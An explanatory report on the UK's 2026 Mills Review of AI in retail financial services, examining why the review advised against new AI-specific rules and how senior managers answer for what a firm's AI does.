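# The Mills Review and the case for no new AI rules for UK financial firms (July 2026)

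## What did the Mills Review say about new AI rules?

*The Mills Review* (2026), by Sheldon Mills, is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change UK retail financial services by 2030. These are the bank accounts, loans, insurance, savings, pensions and payments that firms sell to the public. The report's main finding on regulation is that the existing framework "remains sound". Mills saw no need to replace it and proposed no rulebook for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published the report on 6 July 2026.

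Two days later the trade publication Compliance Week reported the outcome as "no new rules". Its reporter, Neil Hodge, wrote that none were on the horizon and that the FCA's current framework would remain fit for purpose. He also reported the warning that AI could reshape the sector by 2030. His account was accurate as of July 2026, but "on the horizon" is a forecast, and Mills was more careful about the future than the phrase suggests.

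The report has no legal force. The FCA's Board commissioned it from Mills, who was an executive director of the FCA, and decisions on his recommendations rest with the Board and the FCA's Executive. Its publication on 6 July changed nothing in the FCA's Handbook, so a bank that used AI to answer customers' questions still owed them the same duties. Mills worded his recommendations as things the FCA "should consider". His glossary comes with a warning that its definitions are not a fixed FCA position, so a firm would be unwise to rely on those definitions in an argument with its supervisor.

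The review took about half a year. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the regulator opened a call for views on 26 January and closed it on 24 February. The questions covered how AI might develop, including systems that act more independently, and how that could affect markets, firms and consumers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). Mills received 140 written submissions. FCA staff ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds, and the polling company Yonder Consulting then surveyed 5,026 UK adults for him in April. His team also spoke to regulators abroad. This is good evidence of what firms and consumers think, but the verdict on the rules is largely Mills's own judgement, informed by what respondents told him.

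Mills also reviewed the rules as an insider. In his foreword he writes that he was proud to help build the FCA's approach through the Consumer Duty, one of the main sets of rules he found sound. That doesn't make him wrong, and most respondents agreed with him.

Mills recommended keeping the regulators' existing policy after testing it against a future in which AI does much more. The FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Bank of England had consistently signalled that they would oversee AI through existing frameworks rather than AI-specific rules, as Inside Global Tech noted in *AI in FS* (2026). In this debate, "AI-specific rules" means binding requirements that apply to a firm because it uses AI, as opposed to rules that apply whatever technology it uses.

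The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the review in the regulator's announcement, thanking Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report". He called the FCA's reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime "critical" to keeping pace with a fast-changing environment. Alder presented the recommendations as building on work already under way, such as letting firms test their AI with the FCA, but he did not commit the Board to any of the seven.

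### Who makes the rules, and what counts as one

Four bodies make the rules for UK financial firms. Parliament passes the statutes, chiefly the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which give the regulators their powers and objectives. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides through secondary legislation which activities need a regulator's authorisation. Within those limits, the FCA writes rules on how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, writes rules on matters such as capital and risk management. Both regulators oversee large banks, while mortgage brokers and financial advisers normally deal only with the FCA.

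The FCA's Handbook contains both rules and guidance, and a letter beside each provision shows which it is. Rules are binding. If a firm breaks one, the FCA can fine it, censure it publicly or restrict its business, and for some rules a private customer who has lost money can sue. Before making a rule, the FCA must usually publish a draft, consult on it and set out the costs and benefits. Guidance explains how the FCA interprets a rule or suggests a way to comply with it. A firm may ignore guidance if it meets the rule another way, and nobody can punish it just for departing from guidance.

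In practice, the line between rules and guidance is not always sharp. If a firm follows FCA guidance in the circumstances it was written for, the FCA treats the firm as having complied with the relevant rule, so compliance departments tend to follow it. The Consumer Duty, for example, is set out in binding rules, but a long separate guidance document explains what the FCA expects. New guidance on AI could therefore significantly change what firms do without adding any rules. Much of what Mills recommends for firms is guidance of this kind, including clearer and stronger expectations about how they show that they have AI under control.

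Mills is confident in the present rules largely because they are what regulators call outcomes-based, meaning they set the result a firm must achieve and let the firm choose the method. A prescriptive rule might require a bank to print the interest rate in a box at the top of a letter. An outcomes-based rule requires the bank to communicate so that customers can make properly informed decisions. This requirement applies equally to a letter, an app or a chatbot, so the regulator doesn't have to rewrite it when the technology changes. However, the firm has to work out what is good enough and be ready to prove it.

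Four sets of existing rules carry most of the weight in the review:

- The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.
- The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals personally accountable for defined areas of a firm, and expects each of them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there.
- The operational resilience rules require firms to identify their important services and stay within set limits on how long these may be disrupted, and a companion regime lets HM Treasury designate critical suppliers for direct oversight.
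- The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not, and it includes the boundary between regulated personal advice and general guidance.

### Five levels of autonomy

Mills judged these rules against a scale of how much AI does by itself, which he calls the autonomy spectrum, rather than against AI in general. The scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a July 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Kerry Berchem traces the scale to this essay and summarises the essay in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Each level is named after the human's role, so at the "consultant" level the AI consults the person.

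Take a saver with money in an account that pays almost no interest. (The example is less contrived than it sounds, since Mills puts the total in low-interest accounts at £300 billion.)

At level 1 the saver is an operator. She asks an AI tool to explain the terms of her account or summarise those of another. The tool responds only when she asks, and she takes every step herself.

At level 2 she is a collaborator, and she and the AI compare savings accounts. She tells it she may need the money within a year, so it drops the fixed-term accounts. She also corrects something it has misunderstood, and the list improves. Berchem explains that, in the original essay, the user at this level can see all of the agent's work and take it over at any point.

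At level 3, consultant, the AI takes the lead. It draws up a plan for switching accounts and asks for her preferences. She still decides, but she now chooses among options the AI has selected and ranked. Mills sees new risks that she will rely on the AI too much and that its output will start to work like financial advice.

At level 4, the AI fills in the application for the new account and prepares the transfer, and the saver's role is to approve the key steps. How well this works depends largely on whether she reads what she is approving. The Knight essay warns of users who drift into rubber-stamping.

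At level 5 she is an observer. She has set limits in advance, perhaps on which kinds of bank the AI may use and how much it must leave in her current account. Within those limits, the AI moves her money whenever a better rate appears and keeps a log she can check afterwards. If a transfer goes wrong, she may find out days later, and it could be hard to establish whether she consented to it. The two versions of the scale differ somewhat at this level. In the essay, by Berchem's account, the observer can only switch the system off, while in Mills's chapter on firms observers can step in when a system goes outside its agreed limits.

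The same levels apply to staff inside firms. An engineer at a bank might ask AI to explain code (level 1) or approve each release of software that AI has written and tested (level 4). Mills notes that if a lender already assessed loan applications automatically, adding AI barely moves the process along the spectrum, because no person was making the decision before. This is consistent with a scale that measures how the human role changes, but it means a firm could change how it makes some very important decisions without its position on the scale changing.

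The headline finding depends on where a use of AI falls on the spectrum. In his executive summary, Mills calls the framework sound with little qualification. In the chapter on regulation, he ties this to cases where AI supports human decisions, and he points out that the framework was designed for services in which people make and approve the decisions. Broadly, he thinks the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime work well through the first three levels and come under strain at the fourth and fifth. He sees pressure on operational resilience and the regulatory perimeter at earlier levels.

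### How far firms had got by mid-2026

For an overall picture of how far firms have adopted AI, Mills relied on a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages. The most established uses were internal, such as automating processes, writing software and managing data. The most common customer-facing use was AI-powered customer support, at 74%. More than half of the industry respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, which pursues a goal by taking actions and using other software, though mostly within narrow limits and with human oversight. Similar surveys two years earlier had found almost no use of agentic AI.

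This matches what UK firms told Mills directly. Most of their systems had little autonomy and left staff as operators or collaborators. Software development had gone further, with some developers already acting as consultants or approvers to coding agents. Some firms had introduced systems of cooperating agents for internal processes, and a few people were considering how to build an "AI-native" financial firm from scratch.

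The best UK figures came after the review, from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank runs with the FCA. Firms could respond until 31 July (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so their answers describe roughly the time when Mills reported. The results came out on 26 October, when Jakubowski reported the headline figure of 86% adoption in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

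About 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. These figures appear in a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they were reporting on themselves. The survey was also voluntary, so firms with something to report may well have been more likely to respond.

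An earlier edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that another 10% planned to start within three years. If those plans held, about 85% would be using it by late 2027. The sector reached that level more than a year early, although the samples differ between editions, so a gap of a few percentage points may not mean much.

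If "high autonomy" in the survey means something like Mills's fourth and fifth levels (the two scales were not built to match), then nearly all UK firms were using AI in the range where he thinks the main duties on firms still work. This is decent support for his finding for 2026, but it is less clear how long it will hold. Mills expects leading firms to have built AI into almost every part of their business by 2030. He also cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, of the software tasks that leading models can complete unaided about half the time. In March 2024 these were tasks that take a person around four minutes, and by February 2026 they were tasks that take 12 hours. Firms' caution limits autonomy at least as much as the technology does, and that caution can fade quickly once competitors start to save money.

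### Seven recommendations, and what they leave open

Mills made seven recommendations to the Board and Executive. Slightly shortened, and with his purpose in each case, they are:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, starting with a review of general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
2. Strengthen coordination with other authorities, in the UK and abroad, on AI risks that spread across many firms.
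3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI, clarify how the existing rules apply to it, and adapt them where necessary.
4. Scale up the AI Lab, the FCA's unit for AI innovation and testing, so that the regulator can assess models for itself.
5. Lay the foundations for "agentic finance", in which AI agents act for customers, by settling how firms identify such agents, what authority the agents have and who answers for them.
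6. Build a supervisory model in which the FCA uses AI to spot problems and human supervisors keep the decisions.
7. Develop a free, trustworthy AI service that helps people understand and manage their money.

None of these is a rule for firms that use AI, and Mills writes in his foreword that the pace of change does not mean anyone should "rush to write rules". Alongside the review, the FCA promised a publication on good and poor AI practice later in the year, which is not a rule either. On this reading, Compliance Week was correct.

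Scottish Legal News, by contrast, ran its story under the headline *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*, because the first recommendation raises the question of whether general-purpose AI tools should come under regulatory oversight. The law firm CMS, in *The Mills Review* (2026), accepted that the framework was broadly sound but told clients that adaptation "will be required" as AI becomes more autonomous. These reports are compatible because Compliance Week described the duties of firms that the FCA already regulates, Scottish Legal News focused on companies that it mostly doesn't regulate, and CMS looked further ahead.

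The review's text supports CMS. Mills writes that once systems move beyond level 4 towards full autonomy, certain frameworks "will require adaptation". He is unsure about the timing but much more confident that adaptation will be needed. His third recommendation asks the FCA to use what it learns from supervising firms to decide when clarifying existing rules is no longer enough, and to make its rulemaking fast enough to respond.

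The fifth recommendation may come closest to an AI-specific requirement. Mills suggests minimum conditions for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf, including a verifiable mandate that states what the agent may do, within what limits, and how the customer can withdraw permission. A firm would have to meet these conditions because an AI agent was involved. Mills wants them to build on existing regulation rather than form a new regime, and he prefers to develop them as standards within Open Finance, the FCA's project for letting customers share their financial data securely between providers. He doesn't settle whether they would be rules, guidance or an industry standard.

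The FCA could make only some later changes itself. It could write a new Handbook rule on its own authority after consulting, but HM Treasury decides whether to extend the regulatory perimeter to an AI company, and the FCA can only recommend it. Mills also suggests that the FCA seek direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the Competition and Markets Authority now enforces. The FCA would need the government's backing and probably new legislation to get those powers.

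## Why did the review advise against AI-specific rules?

The FCA had ruled out AI-specific rules well before the review appeared, so Mills was checking an existing policy. He gives five reasons for keeping it, spread over nearly a hundred pages, but never combines them into one argument. The most persuasive is that existing rules bind a firm whatever software it uses. The FCA's chief executive has repeatedly stressed the speed of AI, but this supports a narrower conclusion than he draws from it.

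### The policy before the review

In 2022 the FCA and the Bank of England published a joint discussion paper on how their rules applied to AI, and asked how the framework might need to change. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told MPs in her letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. Respondents also suggested that live guidance or examples of best practice could help, because the technology was changing quickly.

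The FCA's 2024 AI Update explained how existing rules apply to firms that use AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) names the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime as the main ones. The trade publication A-Team Insight adds the rules on governance, outsourcing and operational resilience, and reports that the FCA thinks existing frameworks capture most AI risks.

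In January 2025 the FCA presented its policy of not writing AI rules as part of a programme to support economic growth. *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), a reply from FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi to the Prime Minister, includes this item among the regulator's existing plans: "Avoid additional regulations for AI by relying on existing frameworks." Rathi gave no further argument for it. Much of the letter is about lighter regulation in general, such as no longer expecting each firm's board to have a champion for the Consumer Duty. He also asked ministers to accept that "there will be failures" if regulators allow more risk, and suggested that measures of tolerable failure could help.

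The FCA was treating AI much as it treats other new problems. The FCA (2025) said in its response to the Treasury's remit letter that it would look to existing rules, particularly the Consumer Duty, before deciding whether a new harm needed new rules or guidance. According to City AM's *FCA chief*, Rathi told a podcast that the move to outcomes-based regulation "will mean less rules in the future". When the FCA gathered its position on AI on a web page in September 2025, the law firm Freshfields described the position as "No New Rules (For Now)".

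Rathi gave a fuller explanation on 3 December 2025, at the Financial Times's Global Banking Summit. He said that "the frontier of that technology is moving every three to six months", which made traditional regulatory methods ineffective, according to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025). He also promised that the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong". The law firm BCLP, in *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), took his remarks as confirmation that the FCA would not introduce AI-specific rules. Mills was free to disagree, but respondents already knew the chief executive's view when Mills opened his call for views less than eight weeks later.

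### Rules that apply whatever the technology

Mills writes that the framework "was designed to flex across changing business models" (p. 8). He adds that the regulatory perimeter covers regulated activities whatever technology a firm uses, and that the regime for critical suppliers is also technology-neutral (p. 82).

If two insurers overcharge the same group of elderly customers, one with a machine-learning model and the other with a spreadsheet, the customers lose the same amount and both insurers have committed the same breach under the existing rules. An AI-specific rule would apply only to the first insurer, which would then have a reason to argue that its model wasn't AI. That dispute could take a long time to settle. The review's glossary defines AI partly as systems that infer from data to generate outputs such as predictions, which might include a credit-scoring formula of a kind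 that lenders have used for decades.

However, the argument from neutrality shows only that existing rules apply to AI. They may still work badly if they depend on a person being involved. Mills writes on page 87 that existing payment frameworks "assume human approval" and don't fit payments that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf. If a rule depends on a customer approving each payment, it works badly once she has told an agent to pay her bills for the next year, even if its wording is neutral about technology. Mills also cites a 2025 paper by the Law Commission, the body that recommends reforms to the law in England and Wales. The paper found that consumer protection legislation is technology-neutral, but that its effectiveness can depend on the context and it may need reform.

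Regulators can also take a middle course between neutral rules and an AI rulebook. In 2023 the Bank issued principles for banks on managing the risks of their models, the quantitative tools they use to price loans or estimate losses. Breeden describes the principles as technology-agnostic, but says the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI. Banks have to follow them whether or not they use AI, and the principles cover the problems AI raises. The FCA could do something similar within the Consumer Duty without creating a separate regime.

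### How much the speed of AI proves

Mills says in his foreword (page 3) that the pace of change was the surprise of the review. Since he started in late 2025, developers had released more than 20 frontier models, the most capable kind, and hundreds of smaller variants. Rathi said that "legislation will never keep up" in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), a speech he gave two weeks before the review came out.

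A count of releases is a crude measure, because many new models improve only slightly on the last one. The METR measurements that Mills also uses are better evidence, and they imply that the length of task leading models can complete doubled roughly every three months. An FCA speech, *A reform-minded regulator*, cites a slower rate, with capabilities doubling every seven months. Both rates are very fast compared with rule-making. If the FCA took a year to draft, consult on and make a rule, the frontier would move two to four times in that period, on Rathi's estimate.

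This is a strong reason to avoid detailed technical rules. A regulator writing in 2023 might have required staff to check a sample of a chatbot's answers each week. That rule would help little with an agent that compares accounts, fills in forms and moves money, because the harm may come from what the agent did, even if its messages were accurate.

Fast change in AI is a much weaker argument against broad duties. The FCA could, for example, require firms to keep a list of the AI systems that affect customers, test each system again after a material change, and let customers ask for a person to review an important decision. These duties aren't tied to any type of model or method of testing, and they would have made as much sense in 2023 as they do now. The FCA defends the Consumer Duty on the ground that a broad duty lasts while technology changes, so it can't easily argue that fast change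 rules out a broad duty about AI.

The FCA could still object that such duties would add little to firms' existing obligations. That may be right for some of them, and data-protection law already gives people certain rights over automated decisions. But someone would have to show this for each duty, and Mills's chapter on regulation doesn't compare the existing framework with any particular AI duty. Rathi's position is also less absolute than his line about legislation suggests, since he said in the same speech that "in some areas, we will still need detailed rules".

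Rapid change can also be a reason to start regulating early. In that speech Rathi recalled that Buy Now Pay Later, a form of short-term credit offered at the checkout, took about six years to come within the FCA's perimeter. He used the example to show that the FCA had intervened without waiting for the law. It also shows how long full regulation can take once people agree that they need it, and such a delay matters more when the product changes every few months.

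Rathi cited the European Union, which had paused parts of its AI Act, as a warning against acting too soon. According to Sofia Gerace's *UK financial watchdog to hold off on AI rules, Rathi says* (2025), the FCA complained that the EU had moved too early and that early rules risk becoming outdated. The pause is decent evidence that a detailed law is hard to introduce on schedule, but weaker evidence that its duties are wrong, because legislators can postpone a sensible duty when firms or officials aren't ready for it.

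### What the 140 respondents asked for

Mills writes on page 8 that respondents to his engagement paper, which set out his call for views, "did not seek changes to this system" but wanted clarity about how to interpret it. How much this proves depends on who responded. In Annex II, Mills summarises the 140 responses and mentions financial firms, technology companies, consumer advisers and advocacy groups, but he doesn't say how many responses came from each. The call was open for about four weeks, and the respondents chose themselves. Regulated firms would have to pay to comply with any new rules, so they had a reason to prefer clarification of the existing ones.

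He sorts the responses under six headings, from the technology to the regulatory framework. Respondents largely agreed that AI would cut firms' operating costs, and that control of the app or agent people use to choose financial products would become an important source of market power. They expected firms to stay cautious about high-stakes uses until those firms had more confidence in the systems. They disagreed about whether AI would let in new competitors or entrench the large firms, and had fewer concrete views on the wider economy. Several worried that basing insurance prices on more detailed personal data could make cover unaffordable for people at higher risk.

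The annex contains a few percentages, but they are hard to use. For example, "around 75% certainty" among respondents that markets will fragment could be either the share who expected fragmentation or their average confidence in it.

Respondents broadly supported the existing regulatory frameworks, and other evidence suggests that this support is sincere. The feedback in 2022 was similar. Breeden describes three roundtables that the Bank held in late 2025, two with banks and one with insurers, where participants supported the PRA's framework as it relates to AI and said that risk management would have to evolve as firms adopted more complex systems. Together, these responses indicate that regulated firms don't want an AI rulebook and think they can work with the rules they have.

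That is better evidence of whether the rules obstruct firms than of whether they protect customers. The 2022 finding was explicitly about barriers to adoption. A bank can truthfully say that nothing in the rules stops it from using AI and still have little idea how its customers fare when they rely on AI elsewhere.

Consumer advisers and advocacy groups are better placed to know, and they were less comfortable. On page 122 Mills records that they reported "multiple cases of harm already occurring", including people who made poor financial decisions because AI had given them inaccurate or incomplete information. He doesn't say how many cases there were, how much people lost or which tools they had used. The choice of tool matters most, because if a bank's chatbot misled people, the existing rules applied and either failed or went unenforced. If people had asked a general-purpose tool such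 as ChatGPT, a new rule for banks would not have helped, and the reports are evidence about the regulatory perimeter.

Two pages later, in the part of the annex on regulation, he reports a "relatively strong view" that the frameworks will become harder to apply as AI plays a larger part in decisions. Respondents gave examples under the Consumer Duty, such as proving that a customer understood a personalised product. Firms also expected to remain responsible for outcomes, while many of them knew little about how their suppliers' models behave. Respondents were also concerned that AI systems outside the perimeter could offer something close to regulated advice without the same protection for customers. That last concern is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that nobody sought changes, unless "this system" on page 8 means only the duties on firms the FCA already regulates.

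In the consumer survey, 67% of respondents were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong. When asked what would make them more willing to use AI for their finances, they most often chose clear protections in that event (32%). Those protections could come from a new rule or from better use of an existing one. The "did not seek changes" response is therefore good evidence of what the industry wants but little evidence of what customers need.

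### Growth, certainty and guidance

Mills also argues, on page 81, that clearer guidance for senior managers could give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous AI, and that mass adoption could support long-term growth and competitiveness. The FCA has a secondary legal objective to promote both, so it is entitled to take this into account.

But rules can also give firms certainty, sometimes more than guidance does. A compliance officer deciding what a "good outcome" means for a customer talking to a chatbot might be glad of a short, binding answer. New rules would also bring costs, perhaps large ones, but Mills doesn't estimate them. His one-page annex on growth lists ways AI could raise productivity or improve household finances, and includes an outside estimate of £6.4 billion a year in benefits from greater financial inclusion. It doesn't compare growth with and without AI rules.

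His remaining reason is that clarity "can be delivered through guidance without legislative change" (p. 98). He is discussing general-purpose AI tools and the perimeter there, so this shouldn't be read as a wider claim about firms' duties. Guidance can explain where the perimeter is but can't move it. The FCA doesn't need legislation to make rules for firms already inside the perimeter either.

The FCA can revise guidance more easily than rules when the technology changes, but guidance doesn't bind firms and tends to accumulate. While Mills was recommending more of it, the FCA was retiring more than 100 pages of outdated guidance and withdrawing hundreds of supervisory publications, according to its response to the Treasury's remit letter.

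### The Treasury Committee's case

MPs on the House of Commons Treasury Committee made the main opposing case nearly six months before the review. The committee scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. It can question their officials and publish recommendations, but it can't make rules or force anyone to follow its advice. In February 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the financial regulators were doing enough about the risks of AI. *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, concluded that they were not.

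The MPs noted how common AI had become, especially among insurers and international banks, according to the law firm RPC's summary in *AI in financial services*. The committee feared that lenders and insurers would make decisions customers could not understand. Someone refused a loan might never learn why, and if the AI had made a mistake, it might be unclear who was responsible. Senior managers also have to show that they understand and control systems that are difficult to explain.

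In its defence, the FCA said its rules covered all this. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told MPs that the current regime gave it "enough regulatory bite that we don't need to write new rules for AI". In oral evidence to Parliament, she also described the UK's approach to AI as "vertical", meaning each regulator deals with AI in its own sector, with no single AI law covering all sectors.

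The committee was not persuaded. It found that the three authorities, whose approach it called "wait-and-see", were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, as City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* reported. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, wrote in the same newspaper that she did not feel confident the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident. Much of the committee's complaint was that an authority can have strong enough rules and still be slow to use them.

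Its main requests followed from that:

- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specifically about AI, so that firms are ready for market shocks that AI causes.
- HM Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical suppliers by the end of 2026, using a power it had held for over a year.
- Firms should get clearer guidance on how the existing rules apply to their use of AI.

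None of these is a new rule for firms that use AI. The regulators run stress tests themselves, and the power to designate suppliers already existed. Guidance explains what the Consumer Duty already requires of a bank's chatbot, whereas an AI-specific rule would require something more. Some who welcomed the committee's report thought, roughly, that the existing rules were adequate but poorly explained. Matthew Connell is policy director of the Personal Finance Society (PFS), a professional body for financial advisers. In the CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*, he said that good governance could address the risks "without the need for AI-specific regulation".

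The committee's report supports the claim that the authorities were too slow and too vague. That can be true even if Mills is right to advise against AI-specific rules, so the report does not clearly support an AI rulebook.

### How the regulators and the government replied

The committee published the official replies on 16 April 2026 as *AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label, as Laura Wiles reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They said that existing frameworks already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk.

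The Bank's reply was the most detailed. Breeden listed the model-risk principles, AI's place among the PRA's supervisory priorities for 2026, a regular survey of firms, and the AI Consortium, a forum where the authorities meet firms and technology companies. She agreed with the committee that stress tests are valuable, but did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test. She said the Bank was working through AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing. It was also developing simulations of AI trading agents to find out when they might all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse.

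Many of the steps Breeden listed are ways of learning about AI, which is useful but not quite what the MPs had asked for. She also reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had seen no evidence that firms were using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. But the committee thought the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". If they do, the authorities need their plans ready in advance, as the MPs had argued. Breeden said the Bank was keeping under review whether "further action or guardrails" might be needed.

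The FCA was more combative. It told the committee that its approach had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because the technology required it, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. It agreed to share examples of best practice. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the reply, it also pointed to its testing services for firms and the coming Mills Review, and welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act. So the FCA objects to new AI duties for the financial firms it regulates, but not to every legal change aimed at AI.

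The Treasury shared the committee's aim of safe adoption and said existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI. It expected to make its first decisions on designating suppliers during 2026. Hillier thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but, according to Computer Weekly, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". That week, large UK banks were in talks with the authorities about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found decades-old software vulnerabilities.

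When Mills reported in July, he sided with the FCA on new rules but was closer to the committee on guidance. On page 92 he calls for "adaptive guidance" on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which goes further than the examples of best practice the FCA had promised in April. He gave the committee less of what it wanted on timing. He suggests on page 98 that the thresholds for stepping in on AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter should focus on "observed consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage". Consumer groups had already told him they were seeing harm, but he doesn't say how much harm the FCA should see before it acts.

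## Who inside a firm answers for what its AI does?

When a bank's AI harms customers, the bank answers for it. The FCA can't fine the AI system, and nobody can sue or prosecute it, because AI systems have no legal personality, as Mills notes from the Law Commission's work. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named person at the bank may also have to answer for the harm, and the regulators can fine that person or ban them from senior jobs.

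### How the regime works

A bank that wants to appoint a new head of consumer lending must get the regulators' approval before she starts, and they can refuse if they think she isn't fit for the job. Fewer people may need this approval in future. The FCA has proposed that for some roles firms should simply notify it of an appointment, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

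With the application, the bank submits a Statement of Responsibilities. According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), this lists the areas of the firm she will manage. If her statement covers consumer lending and the bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the model's decisions fall in her area, even if she has never seen its code.

Once in the job, she has to follow conduct rules. She must take reasonable steps to make sure her part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulatory requirements, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. She may delegate, but only to a suitable person whose work she oversees, and she must tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told, according to another law firm, Doyle Clayton. These rules concern her own behaviour, so the FCA can act against her for breaking them even if the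 bank has broken no rule.

She also has a "duty of responsibility", which applies when the bank does break a rule. It came into force for banks in May 2016, and the regime has since spread to nearly all authorised firms. Section 66A(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* (2017), contains the legal test. To hold her liable, the FCA has to show that:

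1. the firm breached a relevant requirement;
2. at that time she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
3. she did not take the steps that a person in her position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The FCA carries the burden of proof on all three. Parliament had originally legislated to make managers prove that they took reasonable steps, but it replaced that provision in 2016. The change matters more with AI than with older software. If nobody can explain why a system went wrong, it may be hard to say what would have prevented the harm, and the manager gets the benefit of that doubt.

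The standard in the third condition depends on her position, so she can't excuse herself by saying she knew nothing about machine learning. But the FCA doesn't have to act every time it could. When deciding whether to act, it considers how serious the breach was, what her responsibilities were and whether action would be proportionate. It also treats disciplinary action against senior managers and other individuals as one of its main deterrents, according to *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* in its Handbook.

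### Which managers cover AI

No senior role is specifically for AI. The FCA and the PRA told the Treasury Committee that firms don't need one, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Addleshaw Goddard's lawyers expect that, in practice, attention will fall on the chief operations function (SMF24 in the regulators' numbering), which normally covers technology. The chief risk function (SMF4) covers the controls on the risks a firm takes.

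DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that these roles exist mainly at banks, insurers and the largest firms that only the FCA regulates, which face additional requirements under the regime. At a small mortgage broker, the chief executive or another director is more likely to be responsible for AI.

Managers who run business areas are responsible too. If AI helps to decide insurance claims, the person in charge of claims may have to answer for the results. Addleshaw Goddard think it unlikely that such a manager could avoid responsibility by pointing to colleagues in IT or risk.

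The regulators' refusal to create an AI role seems right to me, or at least easy to defend, because a single "head of AI" would give the other managers someone to blame. But when responsibility is shared, the head of lending may assume that the risk team is checking the model, while the risk team assumes that IT would have told them about any change.

### An illustrative case: a bought-in credit model

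In a hypothetical case, a bank rents a credit model from a software company and lets it decide on personal loans automatically. The model accepts 6,000 of 10,000 applicants a month. In March the supplier installs an update, which it describes in its release notes as a routine improvement, and the model now accepts only 5,200. Many of the extra 800 people it refuses are self-employed and would have repaid without difficulty, but the new version gives too much weight to uneven income.

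The bank could easily miss this. It never lends to the people it refuses, so it doesn't find out which of them would have repaid. Its default rate may even fall because the model has become stricter, and a manager who watched only defaults would conclude that the update had worked.

Mills writes that firms answer for outcomes even where their systems rely on external models. A supplier may owe a bank compensation under their contract, but the bank made the commitments to the regulator and is still responsible for meeting them.

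The bank's head of consumer lending is the most exposed, because the refusals happened in her area. The chief operations officer may have to explain why a supplier could change a live system without anyone's agreement, and the chief risk officer why nobody tested the new version. The FCA could pursue more than one of them, for different failures.

The FCA would first have to show that the bank broke a rule. A bank has no general duty to lend, so 800 badly judged refusals are not automatically a breach. It would probably be easier for the FCA to argue that the bank lacked adequate controls than that any particular applicant should have got a loan.

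The case against each manager would then depend largely on records made at the time. For the head of lending, the useful ones would be:

- **Ownership.** Her Statement of Responsibilities and the bank's map of who manages what, showing who had to approve changes to the model.
- **The decision to buy.** The paper on which she or a committee approved the model, with the test results, the known weaknesses and any objections from the risk team.
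- **The contract.** Terms that require the supplier to give notice of updates, let the bank test them first and restore the old version on request.
- **The March test.** A comparison of both versions on the same past applications. This would have shown the 800 extra refusals before any customer felt them.
- **Monitoring.** Monthly acceptance rates for different groups of applicants, a sample of refusals that an underwriter had checked by hand, and the level at which someone had to raise the alarm.
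- **The response.** A dated note of who learned of the problem, what she decided and how quickly the bank went back to the old version.

She doesn't need to have been right. If she saw the fall in March, asked the supplier about it and accepted a plausible answer that later proved wrong, the FCA would struggle to meet the third condition. Her position would be much weaker if she first heard of the update from complaints in June, because asking the supplier for notice of changes is an obvious step that would have taken little effort.

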